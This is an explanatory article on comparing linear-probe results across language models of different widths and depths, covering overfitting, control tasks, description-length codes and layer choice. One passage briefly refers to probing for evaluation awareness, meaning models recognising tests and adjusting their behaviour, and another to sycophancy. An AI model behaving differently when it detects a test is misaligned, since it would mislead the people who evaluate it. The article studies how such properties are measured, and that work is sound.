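# Comparing probe results across language models of different size and training

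## What is a probe, and what can be claimed from probing many models?

A probe is a small classifier, usually a linear one, that researchers train on a language model's internal activations to find out whether they carry some property of the input, such as whether a statement is true or a request is harmful. The language model stays fixed during this training. The probe's score on examples outside its training set measures how readable the property is from the activations. Some researchers now train probes in the same way on many models and compare the scores. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) bases its main results on 20 models, and *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025) covers 60. Comparing the scores is harder than collecting them, because models differ in how many activation values a probe can use, how they split text into tokens and how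 their developers trained them.

Probing is older than today's language models. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio attached linear classifiers to the layers of image-recognition networks to see how well each layer separated the classes. Yonatan Belinkov surveyed the uses and pitfalls of probing in *Probing Classifiers* (2022). In an early comparison across model sizes, *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2024), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark probed Llama-2 models for the locations of places and the dates of events, and got better predictions from the larger models. Llama-2 came out in 2023, so their result is weak evidence about current models.

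### From a sentence to a score

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the lists at that token and the tokens before it, and adds the update to the list. The list after a given layer is the token's activation vector at that layer. The model's hidden width, $d$, is the number of values in this vector. A model with 24 layers and a width of 896 produces 24 activation vectors of 896 numbers for every token.

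Developers often release models in families, which share an architecture, a tokenizer (the procedure that splits text into tokens) and a training recipe, and differ mainly in size. For example, *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes seven sizes of openly released model from Alibaba, from 0.5 billion parameters (0.5B) to 72 billion, all with the same vocabulary. Models in a family can also differ in how much data they were trained on. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the previous generation's 0.5B model was trained on 12 trillion tokens, and its 1.5B, 7B and 72B models on 7 trillion.

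To build a probe for truth, Wu and Wei start from facts such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and make a false version of each, in this case by swapping in the Marine Corps. The two sentences are a minimal pair, meaning they differ only in the words that decide the label, so the probe cannot rely on any other difference in wording. They run both sentences through the model and save one activation vector $h$ for each, taken at the last token of the formatted prompt. In Qwen2.5 that token is a line break some way after the statement, so the model has already processed every word of the statement.

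Logistic regression then fits one weight per value of the vector, $w = (w_1, \dots, w_d)$, and a constant $b$, so that

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

estimates the probability that the label is 1. The fitting procedure looks for the weights that make the known labels most probable, and a penalty on large weights discourages it from memorising the training set. Wu and Wei try eight strengths of this penalty.

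There is a simpler way to get a direction. Average the vectors of all positive examples, average those of all negative examples, and subtract:

$$w = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_0 \rVert}$$

The score of a new example is $w \cdot h$, which measures how far its vector lies along the line from one average to the other. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) computed one such difference-of-means direction per layer and reported the layer with the best score. The method has no penalty to tune and needs few examples, but it ignores how much each value varies for reasons unrelated to the label. For example, if one value varies widely with sentence length, logistic regression can learn to give it less weight, but a difference of means cannot. The two methods may therefore rank two models differently, which is a good reason to use the same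 method on both.

The test has to use examples that the probe was not trained on. Wu and Wei hold out 36,000 examples per dataset. For truth, they also hold out whole relations, so the probe is tested on kinds of fact that were not in its training data, such as who is married to whom.

The usual score for a yes-or-no label is AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. For example, suppose "false" is the positive label and a probe gives three false statements scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two true statements scores of 0.5 and 0.2. The false statement scores higher in five of the $3 \times 2 = 6$ pairs of one false and one true statement, all except 0.4 against 0.5. So AUROC is $5/6$, or about 0.83, and the probe error, $1 - \text{AUROC}$, is about 0.17. A tie would count as half a pair. Random guessing gets an AUROC of 0.5 on average,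 and a perfect ranking gets 1.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying all five by ten leaves it unchanged. This is useful when one model's activations are larger than another's. For a graded property, such as the difficulty of a maths problem, the probe is a regression. Lugoloobi and Russell score theirs by Spearman correlation, which compares the predicted order of the problems with the true order and ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation.

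### Four kinds of claim

A study might draw at least four different conclusions from a table of probe scores for many models, and each needs different evidence.

The most modest claim is an existence claim, that every model in the set encodes X. It needs a held-out score clearly above the null baseline (what the method scores on average when there is nothing to find) in each model separately, so the lowest score is the one to check. Lugoloobi and Russell's headline result is a correlation of 0.88 for the difficulty of problems from the AMC, a school mathematics competition, with labels from human success rates. The bottom of their reported range, about 0.82, is more relevant to an existence claim. Such a claim also needs some assurance that the wording alone does not reveal the label, which can happen even with careful data. When Wu and Wei gave a classifier single statements about people's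 given names, it reached an AUROC of 0.85, presumably because the right answer tends to look like the name ("Genichi", "Gen'ichi").

A trend claim holds that larger models encode X more readably. Its evidence is a size slope, the change in the score per fixed multiple of model size, along with the uncertainty of that slope. Lugoloobi and Russell fit

$$1 - \rho = C \cdot N^{-\alpha}$$

where $\rho$ is a model's best correlation and $N$ its number of parameters. For the AMC problems they get $\alpha = 0.045$, which means that a model ten times larger has a gap to perfection about 10% smaller. They call this a strong relationship. Yet size accounts for only 40% of the variance in the logarithm of the gap ($R^2 = 0.40$), and for 12% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems whose difficulty labels come from language models' success rates. The fit also pools models from several families and with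 different later training. If the biggest models in such a pool happen to come from the developers with the best data, the slope will credit size with what the data did.

A claim about a trend with model size needs results from several sizes within one family, and from several sizes in other families too, because the slope can differ between families, as Wu and Wei found. Two sizes are not enough to test the shape of the trend, since a straight line fits any two points.

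Location claims concern where in the stack X becomes readable, usually as relative depth, the layer number divided by the total number of layers. Here the evidence has to be the whole curve of scores over layers, because the single best layer can mislead. Lugoloobi and Russell's top three AMC scores come from three models of about 70B parameters:

| Model | Correlation | Best layer | Relative depth |
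|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Llama-70B | 0.884 | 38 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.880 | 61 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 0.878 | 74 | 0.93 |

The relative depths assume that each model has 80 layers, the number that *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) lists for both Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. The scores are nearly equal, but the best layers are almost half the stack apart. We can't tell from the best layers alone whether the models represent difficulty at different depths or the scores vary so little across layers that chance determined which layer scored best. Each score comes from 500 problems, and a correlation of 0.88 on that many problems has a standard error of roughly 0.01, which is more than the whole spread between the three scores.

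The most ambitious claim is that the models encode X in the same way. High scores in every model do not establish this, even if the scores are equal at equal depths. A probe's weights are meaningful only within the model it was trained on. The vectors of Qwen2.5 0.5B and 7B have different numbers of values, so one probe's weights can't be subtracted from the other's. Vectors of the same size would not help much. According to *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024), OLMo-7B and Qwen1.5-7B have the same number of layers and the same width, 4,096. But each model's training started from different random numbers, so the 17th value in one need not correspond to the 17th value in the other.

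To support the claim that two models represent a property in the same way, a researcher has to fit a map between their activations on the same texts, then check that a probe from the first model works on the second through that map. This check needs a baseline, such as a map fitted on shuffled pairings of texts, because a flexible enough map can make unrelated representations match.

Either claim can hold without the other. If every model scores 0.99, the existence claim holds but no trend is visible. There may also be a real trend when the smallest model scores at chance, but then the existence claim fails for the set as a whole.

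### The same recipe on different architectures

All four claims depend on measuring the same thing in each model. This is hard even within the Qwen2.5 family, whose models share a tokenizer and training recipe.

| Qwen2.5 size | Width | Layers | Weights, one-layer probe | Weights, all-layer probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 896 | 24 | 896 | 21,504 |
| 1.5B | 1,536 | 28 | 1,536 | 43,008 |
| 3B | 2,048 | 36 | 2,048 | 73,728 |
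| 7B | 3,584 | 28 | 3,584 | 100,352 |
| 14B | 5,120 | 48 | 5,120 | 245,760 |
| 32B | 5,120 | 64 | 5,120 | 327,680 |
| 72B | 8,192 | 80 | 8,192 | 655,360 |

The layer counts come from *Qwen2.5 Technical Report*. The widths up to 32B are those in *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024), on a set of programming models that take their architecture directly from Qwen2.5, and the 72B width is in *Tile-Level Activation Overlap for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026). The last two columns are arithmetic: the width, and the width times the number of layers. (Wu and Wei use both designs, and their count for the all-layer probe at 7B is the same 100,352.)

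A logistic regression on one layer has 896 weights in the smallest model (0.5B) and more than nine times as many in the largest (72B). If each probe is trained on 1,000 labelled examples, the 0.5B probe has fewer weights than examples, while the 72B probe has about eight weights per example. Without a penalty on its weights, the 72B probe can almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if they were assigned at random. A higher score at 72B might therefore mean that the property is easier to read from the larger model, or only that the probe has more weights.

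The depth column causes a separate problem. A researcher who tries every layer and keeps the best score has 24 attempts in the smallest model and 80 in the largest, and the best of 80 noisy scores tends to be higher than the best of 24. Lugoloobi and Russell also search over token positions, which with five positions makes 120 candidates in the smallest model and 400 in the largest. For their one-layer probe, Wu and Wei try only fixed relative depths (0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 1.0 in most families), so nearly every model gets the same number of attempts.

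Width and depth don't increase together either. The 3B model has more layers than the 7B model, and the 14B and 32B models have the same width. The mismatch is larger in Google's Gemma 4 family, where *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) lists 42 layers for the model with about 4 billion parameters and 30 for the one with 26 billion. The larger model activates only about 4 billion of its parameters at each step, so it isn't obvious whether its size should count as 4 billion or 26 billion.

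Studies can differ even in how many layers they count in the same model. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* gives Qwen2-7B 29 layers, while Yang and colleagues give it 28. The extra one is most likely the list of numbers fed into the first layer, which common software returns along with the layers' outputs. The difference shifts relative depth only slightly, but "layer 14" in two studies may refer to adjacent layers.

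### Readable versus used

A high probe score shows that a simple formula can recover a property from the activations, but not that the model uses the property. The activation vector is computed from the text and has hundreds or thousands of values, so it retains much of the information in the text whether or not any later layer uses it.

In Wu and Wei's sycophancy data, a user states a claim, the assistant agrees, and the label is whether the claim was false. The assistant's reply is fixed text, identical in both halves of a pair. A probe that does well here separates agreement with false claims from agreement with true ones, but its score doesn't measure how sycophantic the model under study is, because the model did not generate the reply. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* defines evaluation awareness to include both recognising a test and adjusting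 behaviour to it, but the AUROC it reports likewise doesn't measure the adjustment.

Low scores also need careful interpretation, because the property may be present in a form that no linear formula can recover, or the probe may have had too few labeled examples to find it.

To show that a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers must change the activations and observe what the model does. Lugoloobi and Russell tested this in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by using the weights of the difficulty probe as a direction. They added multiples of it, from −3 (towards "easy") to +3 (towards "hard"), to the activations while the model worked on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems. Steering towards "easy" raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt at every level of difficulty, with the largest gain at −3. Steering towards "hard" mostly lowered that share on medium and hard problems.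 On one problem, the unsteered model repeated a single word until it reached the length limit, while the model steered at −3 wrote code and got the right answer.

Steering along the direction clearly changes the output, but it is less clear whether the model uses the direction as an estimate of difficulty. Steering to −3 also made the answers shorter and increased the amount of code in them, and the gain may come mostly from stopping runaway repetition. Steering by the same amount in a random direction would help separate these explanations. The result also comes from a single model with 1.5 billion parameters, so a 70B model would need its own steering experiment even if the probe scored just as well on it.

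## Does a wider model score higher because it is wider?

A probe on a wider model has more weights, which can let it score perfectly on the training examples even when the labels are random. On held-out examples, greater width can raise or lower the score.

### How many random labels a probe can fit

In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover counted how many ways of labelling a set of points a linear classifier can reproduce without error. Take $n$ activation vectors of $d$ values each, and label each one 0 or 1. There are $2^n$ possible labellings. Suppose the points are in general position, meaning that they have no special alignment, such as three points on one line in a plane. Then the number of labellings that a linear probe with a constant term can fit perfectly is

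$$2\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{n-1}{i}$$

This is the form of the count in *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013). (For a probe without the constant, the sum stops one term earlier.) Dividing by $2^n$ gives the chance that the probe can fit labels assigned by coin toss:

$$P = \Pr\left[\text{Binomial}(n-1, \tfrac{1}{2}) \le d\right]$$

In words, it is the chance of getting at most $d$ heads in $n-1$ tosses of a fair coin.

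For four points in a plane, $n = 4$ and $d = 2$, so the count is $2 \times (1 + 3 + 3) = 14$ of the 16 labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the two labellings that no straight line can separate are those that give one label to one pair of diagonally opposite corners and the other label to the other pair.

With 2,000 labelled examples, there are 1,999 tosses, and the expected number of heads is about 1,000, with a standard deviation of 22. The smallest Qwen2.5 model has a width of 896, and the chance of getting 896 or fewer heads is about 2 in a million. The largest has a width of 8,192, and the chance of getting 8,192 or fewer heads is exactly 1, because there are only 1,999 tosses.

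| Qwen2.5 size | Width | Chance of fitting 2,000 random labels | Number of examples at which the chance is one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 896 | 0.000002 | 1,794 |
| 1.5B | 1,536 | practically 1 | 3,074 |
| 7B | 3,584 | 1 | 7,170 |
| 72B | 8,192 | 1 | 16,386 |

The last column is $2(d+1)$. The chance drops sharply around that number of examples, and at a width of 896 it falls from about 99% with 1,700 examples to under 1% with 1,900. The textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) explains that the curve approaches a step at two examples per dimension as the dimension grows.

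So 100% training accuracy on 2,000 examples would be strong evidence at 0.5B that the activations and labels are related, but it is no evidence of this at 72B. Real activations have some alignment, and fewer labellings are separable when points are not in general position, as *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) notes. A penalty on large weights also makes random labels harder to fit. Both effects lower training accuracy by amounts that differ between models, so they don't make it comparable across widths.

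### Below-chance scores on Llama-2-13B

The discussion under the LessWrong post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* contains a real example of a probe with more weights than training examples. The post's author had trained logistic regressions on Llama-2-13B (width 5,120), using a random 80% of 1,500 statements about cities and 1,500 negated ones, or 2,400 statements. By Cover's count, a probe of width 5,120 can fit any labelling of 2,400 points in general position.

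Some of the probes scored below 50% on the held-out statements, though a probe that learned nothing should score near 50%. The author attributed this to the statements being related to each other. Suppose ten statements mention India, five true and five false, and the training set gets all five true ones and three of the false ones. The probe can lower its training error by treating "India" as a sign of truth, but it then gets the two remaining India statements wrong because both are false. The full dataset is balanced, so if either true or false statements about a topic are overrepresented in the training set, they are underrepresented in the test set.

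A narrower probe could make the same mistake, but a probe with 5,120 weights is flexible enough to learn a separate chance pattern for every country. The simplest fix is to split by country, so that all statements about India fall on the same side. One commenter proposed drawing the training and test sets with replacement instead, for example 500 and 100 statements from each of the two datasets, and accepted that some test statements would also appear in training. That is risky at this width because about 28% of the test statements would be repeats. A probe that had memorised its training set would get all of those right, so it could reach up to 64% accuracy even if there were no real pattern to learn.

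### Held-out scores can move either way

Even with a clean split, a fixed label budget hurts a wider probe more. A simple case shows by how much. Suppose the property shifts the activations by $\delta$ along one direction, and every one of the $d$ values also varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1. A researcher has $n$ labelled examples, half positive, and uses the difference of the two class averages as the probe. Each average comes from $n/2$ examples, so each value of the difference is off by a random error with variance $4/n$. Over all $d$ values, the squared errors add up to about $4d/n$. They add noise to the score of every new example, and the expected result is approximately

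$$\text{AUROC} \approx \Phi\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{1 + 4d/(n\delta^2)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\delta = 2$ and 1,000 labels, this gives 0.85 at a width of 896 and 0.68 at a width of 8,192. The exact direction would score 0.92 at both widths. The property is equally strong in both models, and the wider one looks much worse only because its probe has more directions in which to go wrong. It would need about 9,100 labels to reach 0.85.

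Probes on real models should overfit less than this, because most of the variation in the models' activations lies along relatively few directions. The extra values in a wider model may also carry some of the signal, which makes $\delta$ larger. There is evidence that probes on larger models need fewer labels to reach the same score, so overfitting may not always put larger models at a disadvantage.

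Width can also raise held-out scores, because a linear probe may be able to predict a property from many values even if no linear probe could predict it from a few. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) also credits Cover with this idea of using a nonlinear function to map points into a space with more dimensions and separating them there.

The square from above is enough to see how it works. Let $a$ be 1 if a sentence contains "not" and −1 otherwise, and let $b$ be 1 if the sentence without its "not" would be true and −1 if it would be false. The whole sentence is true when $a$ and $b$ differ. This is the diagonal labelling, so no linear probe on $a$ and $b$ alone can read off the truth of the sentence. Now add a third value, $\max(0, a+b)$, which is the kind of thing a single neuron computes. Then

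$$a + b - 2\max(0, a+b) + 1$$

equals 1 when $a$ and $b$ differ and −1 when they agree, so a linear probe on the three values succeeds. Nobody had to train the neuron to do this. A layer with random weights computes many values of the form $\max(0, w_1 a + w_2 b + c)$, and most of those that bend somewhere between the four corners would serve. A wider layer has more of them, so the probe can average out whatever else affects each one. The probe also works on new sentences, since they have the same four combinations of $a$ and $b$.

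A correction for width therefore has to keep the probe from overfitting and also separate what the model learned in training from what a probe could find in a random network of the same shape. Most known corrections only prevent overfitting.

### Penalties and common dimensions

The usual protection against overfitting is a penalty on the size of the weights. The researcher fits the probe by minimising

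$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid h_i) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

for several values of $\lambda$, scores each on a part of the training data that was left out of the fit, and keeps the best. This has to happen separately for each model. If one model's activations are ten times larger than another's, weights a tenth of the size give the same predictions, and the same $\lambda$ then penalises them a hundred times less. Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, show what happens with too weak a penalty. On German words represented by BERT, a language model from 2018, the gap between the training and test loss of a linear probe widened as they weakened the penalty.

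Tuning $\lambda$ for each model makes the comparison fairer and takes so little compute that there is little reason to skip it. But with few labels, the choice of $\lambda$ is noisy. Even a well-tuned probe loses some accuracy to overfitting, and it loses more if the signal is spread over many weak directions.

Another approach is to give every probe the same number of inputs. Principal component analysis finds the $k$ directions along which a model's activations vary most. If $V_k$ is the matrix of those directions and $\bar{h}$ the average activation, the probe gets

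$$z = V_k^{\top}(h - \bar{h})$$

in place of $h$. With $k = 256$, the probes for Qwen2.5 0.5B and 72B both have 256 weights, and neither has any real chance of fitting 2,000 random labels. The researcher should compute the directions from the training texts only, which needs no labels.

Principal component analysis ranks directions by variance and ignores the label, so a property that moves the activations only slightly can fall outside the first 256 directions in one model but not in another. The first 256 directions may also hold 95% of the variance in a narrow model and 80% in a wide one. It makes sense to report that share and to repeat the comparison for several values of $k$, the number of directions kept. If the larger model scores higher at $k = 512$ but lower at $k = 64$, the ranking of the models depends on $k$.

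Studies sometimes give probes the same dimension across models without giving them the same number of weights. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained probes for sentence structure on 32 models of up to 8 billion parameters, and two of their three designs map each activation vector to 256 values. This map is also trained, and it has $256 \times d$ weights, where $d$ is the model's width. That is about a million weights for OLMo-7B (width 4,096) and about 197,000 for the smallest GPT-2 (width 768). Probes on wider models therefore still have more capacity to overfit, even though the map's output is the same size for every model.

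### Control tasks and selectivity

A control task measures how much a probe can achieve by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, built one for part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe predicts which of 45 tags (singular noun, past-tense verb and so on) belongs to a word in a sentence. They drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and gave it to every occurrence of that word, in the training and test sentences alike. A probe can then do well only by working out which word it has in front of it and remembering that word's tag. The difference

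$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

is large if the probe does well on the real tags without being good at memorising. Their results on the first layer of ELMo, another language model from 2018, were:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
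| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All four probes are equally accurate on the real task, so accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer one. The probe with 1,000 hidden units is almost as accurate on random tags as on real ones. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was then the most popular safeguard, but it did not reliably help. It lowered the selectivity of a probe with two hidden layers from 4.2 to 3.4.

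Selectivity can also reverse a ranking. The linear probe scored 96.6 on ELMo's second layer, slightly below its 97.2 on the first, but its selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 against 26.0. Selectivity rose only because accuracy on the control task fell from 71.2 to 65.2. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that probes there use it as a shortcut to the tag.

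That explanation is plausible, but it also shows the method's main weakness for comparing models. A control score depends on both the probe's capacity and how readable word identity is from the activations, and selectivity mixes the two. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem with a different kind of probe, which prompts the language model for the answer. The probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By selectivity it would have been the worst of the probes compared, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that the method wrongly assumes a random task can't draw on anything in the representation.

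*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to how the control task is built. In real English, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The ideal learner for such a task is a lookup table that assigns the most frequent tag to unknown words, but such a table is not ideal for real language. So a probe could do badly on the control task and still be complex in ways that help it on the real one.

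Researchers still use selectivity despite these objections. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives each word a random tag in the same way, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. That claim seems too strong given the prompting result.

For properties of whole statements, such as truth, a researcher must assign the random labels according to something that recurs in the test set, such as the country a statement mentions. If each statement gets its own random label, a probe cannot predict the labels of new statements better than chance, and the control score is 0.5 at every width.

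*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an activation vector from a model's written-out reasoning will help when patched into another run. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. To test for this, one control gives all vectors at the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the vectors at each position, so a probe can beat it only by separating successes from failures at the same position. The probes beat the shuffled control in all 50 cases, by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. This is good evidence that the probes use more than position, but little evidence about width, because the two models have similar widths (4,096 and 3,584) and differ in nearly everything else.

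As a control with real labels, Agarwal and colleagues trained another probe to recover how similar two words are in meaning, using only pairs with the same part of speech. A model with generally better activations should score well on this probe whatever it encodes about sentence structure. This control may be more useful than random labels for comparing models, because it shows whether the larger model does better only on the property in question or on everything.

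### Counting bits

A probe that reaches 97% accuracy after a hundred examples has found something more obvious in the activations than one that needs a hundred thousand. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures this difference in bits. In its setup, Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If both use a probe that gives the correct label probability $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is almost zero when the probe is confident and correct, and one bit when $p = 1/2$.

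Bob doesn't have Alice's trained probe, so the probe has to come out of the transmission too. In the version that Voita and Titov call the online code, Alice sends the first $t_1$ labels without any probe. Both sides train the same probe on those labels and use it to encode the next block, then retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. With $K$ possible labels and blocks ending at $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_S$, the total is

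$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

where $\theta_i$ stands for the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples.

Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels and the blocks end at 125, 250, 500 and 1,000. The first block takes 125 bits for any model. If one model's probes need 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 bits per label in the later blocks, the total is $125 + 62.5 + 75 + 100 = 362.5$ bits. If another model's probes need 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the total is 487.5 bits. The final probes are equally good, but the first model's probe learned faster.

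Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo with a probe of two hidden layers:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random tags (%) | Online code, real / random tags (thousands of bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, yet the random tags took nearly twice as many bits to encode. Across ten probe designs at that layer, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight, but the code for the real tags was always shorter. The code lengths were also steadier than the accuracies. Layer 1 had higher accuracy than layer 2 with one random seed and lower accuracy with another.

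The length of their alternative, the variational code, is the number of bits needed to describe the probe's weights relative to a prior distribution, plus the number needed to describe the labels given those weights. The method also removes units that add more to the code length than they save. At layer 1, the two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for real tags, and to 272 and 260 for random ones. The two codes gave closely matching results, and the online code is much easier to add to an existing study because it only requires training the usual probe on growing subsets of the data.

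When models of different widths are compared, a wide probe is most likely to overfit in the early blocks of the online code. Overconfident mistakes there lengthen the code considerably, since giving the correct label a probability of 0.01 adds 6.6 bits. The regularization penalty therefore needs to be retuned for every block. Even then, a wide model can get a long code because its probe learns slowly, although it would score higher than a narrower model with plenty of labels. Code length is thus a fair measure of which model reveals the property with little data, but not of which model reveals it best.

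Immer and colleagues reach a similar measure from Bayesian statistics. Before seeing any labels, assume that the probe's weights come from a bell curve whose width depends on the penalty $\lambda$. The evidence is the probability that a probe drawn at random from this distribution would give to the actual labels:

$$p(y \mid H, \lambda) = \int p(y \mid H, w)\, p(w \mid \lambda)\, dw$$

where $H$ holds the activations of all the examples. The probabilities of all $2^n$ possible labellings add up to 1, so a probe loose enough to fit any of them gives each one very little. In this way the evidence charges directly for the freedom that Cover's result counts. It is also closely related to the online code. The logarithm of the evidence is a sum of predictions for each label given the ones before it, as if Alice retrained the probe after every single label.

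The researcher picks the $\lambda$ with the highest evidence for each model, and can choose the number of hidden layers in the probe the same way, without a separate validation set. Immer and colleagues applied this to 28 language tasks and never found that random vectors beat trained representations. They made the random vectors as wide as BERT's, which is a useful check on overfitting. On two of the sentence tasks, though, the trained representations barely beat the random vectors.

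The integral has no exact solution for a classifier, so the evidence has to be approximated, and the approximation may not be equally accurate at 896 and 8,192 dimensions. The evidence also depends on the prior, which is the distribution assumed for the weights. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) raises the same objection to description length, arguing that a researcher can make almost any probe look simple by choosing a suitable prior.

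### Accuracy against complexity

Pimentel and colleagues prefer to plot accuracy against complexity rather than combine the two in one formula. They train many probes on each representation, from very simple to very flexible. A probe is on the frontier if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. They compare two representations by their frontiers, or by the area under each frontier, which they call the Pareto hypervolume.

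One of their measures of complexity is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of the weight matrix:

$$\lVert W \rVert_* = \sum_i \sigma_i(W)$$

For a yes-or-no probe with a single row of weights, this measure is just the length of $w$, so it depends on the scale of the activations, and a researcher would have to standardise them first. Another measure of complexity, which doesn't require standardising, is the probe's accuracy on its training set when it is trained on shuffled labels. This measures memorisation directly, and Cover's result already gives its value for unpenalised linear probes. With 2,000 examples, such a probe would have a complexity of practically 1 on every Qwen2.5 model from 1.5B up. The frontier then has only one point for each of these models unless the researcher adds penalised or projected probes, which means dozens of fits per layer.

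Their experiments show the risk of judging a model by its simplest successful probe. On part-of-speech labelling in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, word vectors without context beat BERT at every level of probe complexity, because a word's identity nearly determines its tag. In English, a dictionary built only from the training labels was right 86% of the time. On the harder task of recovering the full grammatical structure of English sentences, the areas were 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText (word vectors without context) and 0.39 for random word vectors. In Marathi, BERT was still slightly behind fastText, with 0.25 against 0.27.

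fastText vectors are narrower than BERT's, 300 values against 768, so these are comparisons across widths of a sort. But the two also differ in what they learned and how, and nothing in the experiments isolates the effect of width. The same goes for Immer and colleagues, who compare the same pair.

### A copy with random weights

To find out what a model's shape contributes to its probe score, a researcher can keep the architecture and tokenizer, replace the trained weights with random ones, and repeat the whole probing procedure with the same texts, layers and number of labels. This untrained copy has the same width as the original, and its layers also produce the accidental nonlinear combinations described above. Making the copy requires no training run, so the method is practical even for large models.

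Untrained copies can score surprisingly well. Hewitt and Liang put an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors, and a linear probe on it reached 96.3% accuracy on part-of-speech tags, close to the 96.6% for ELMo's trained second layer. Only selectivity clearly separated the two, at 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the trained layer. Voita and Titov's first-layer probes reached 97.8% accuracy on the trained model and 95.7% on the random one, while the online code grew from 192,000 bits to 294,000. On the harder task of labelling phrases, accuracy also differed clearly, at 86.4% for the trained model and 77.6% for the random one.

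In both studies the word vectors at the bottom kept their trained values, so the copies were not fully random. Comparing the trained model with such a copy shows what the later layers learned. To measure what the whole model learned, the word vectors must be randomised too. The LessWrong post used a different method for Llama-2-13B, shuffling the entries of each weight matrix along its last dimension. This keeps the values that training produced but destroys their arrangement.

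To test whether width raises the score, a researcher needs an untrained copy of every model size in the family, preferably several with different random seeds, to measure how the copies' scores change with size. Suppose the trained models rise from an AUROC of 0.80 at 0.5B to 0.90 at 72B. If the copies rise from 0.60 to 0.70, the extra width and depth could account for the whole increase. If the copies stay at 0.60, accidental features are an unlikely explanation.

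Overfitting remains a possible explanation in both cases, because a random network spreads its variation over the available directions differently from a trained one, and its probe may need more or fewer labels at the same width. Repeating the comparison with probe training sets of different sizes, such as 500, 2,000 and 8,000 labeled examples, would test this. If the gap between a small and a large model changes sign as the training set grows, a comparison at only one size can't show which model encodes the property more readably.

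## Which layers should be compared when models differ in depth?

The smallest Qwen2.5 model has 24 layers and the largest has 80, so a researcher who wants one probe score per model has to decide which layers to use. Six choices are common, and each measures something different.

| Layers compared | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Same layer number | What can a probe read after the same number of updates? | One number can mean late in one model and early in another |
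| Same relative depth | What can a probe read the same fraction of the way through? | Assumes that deeper models stretch out the same computation |
| Best layer | How readable is the property where it is most readable? | Chance raises the best of many scores |
| Average over layers | How readable is the property at a typical layer? | Mixes the height of the peak with its breadth |
| Small fixed set of relative depths | How readable is the property at a few places chosen in advance? | Can miss a narrow peak |
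| All layers in one probe | How much can a probe read from the whole stack? | More weights, so more overfitting |

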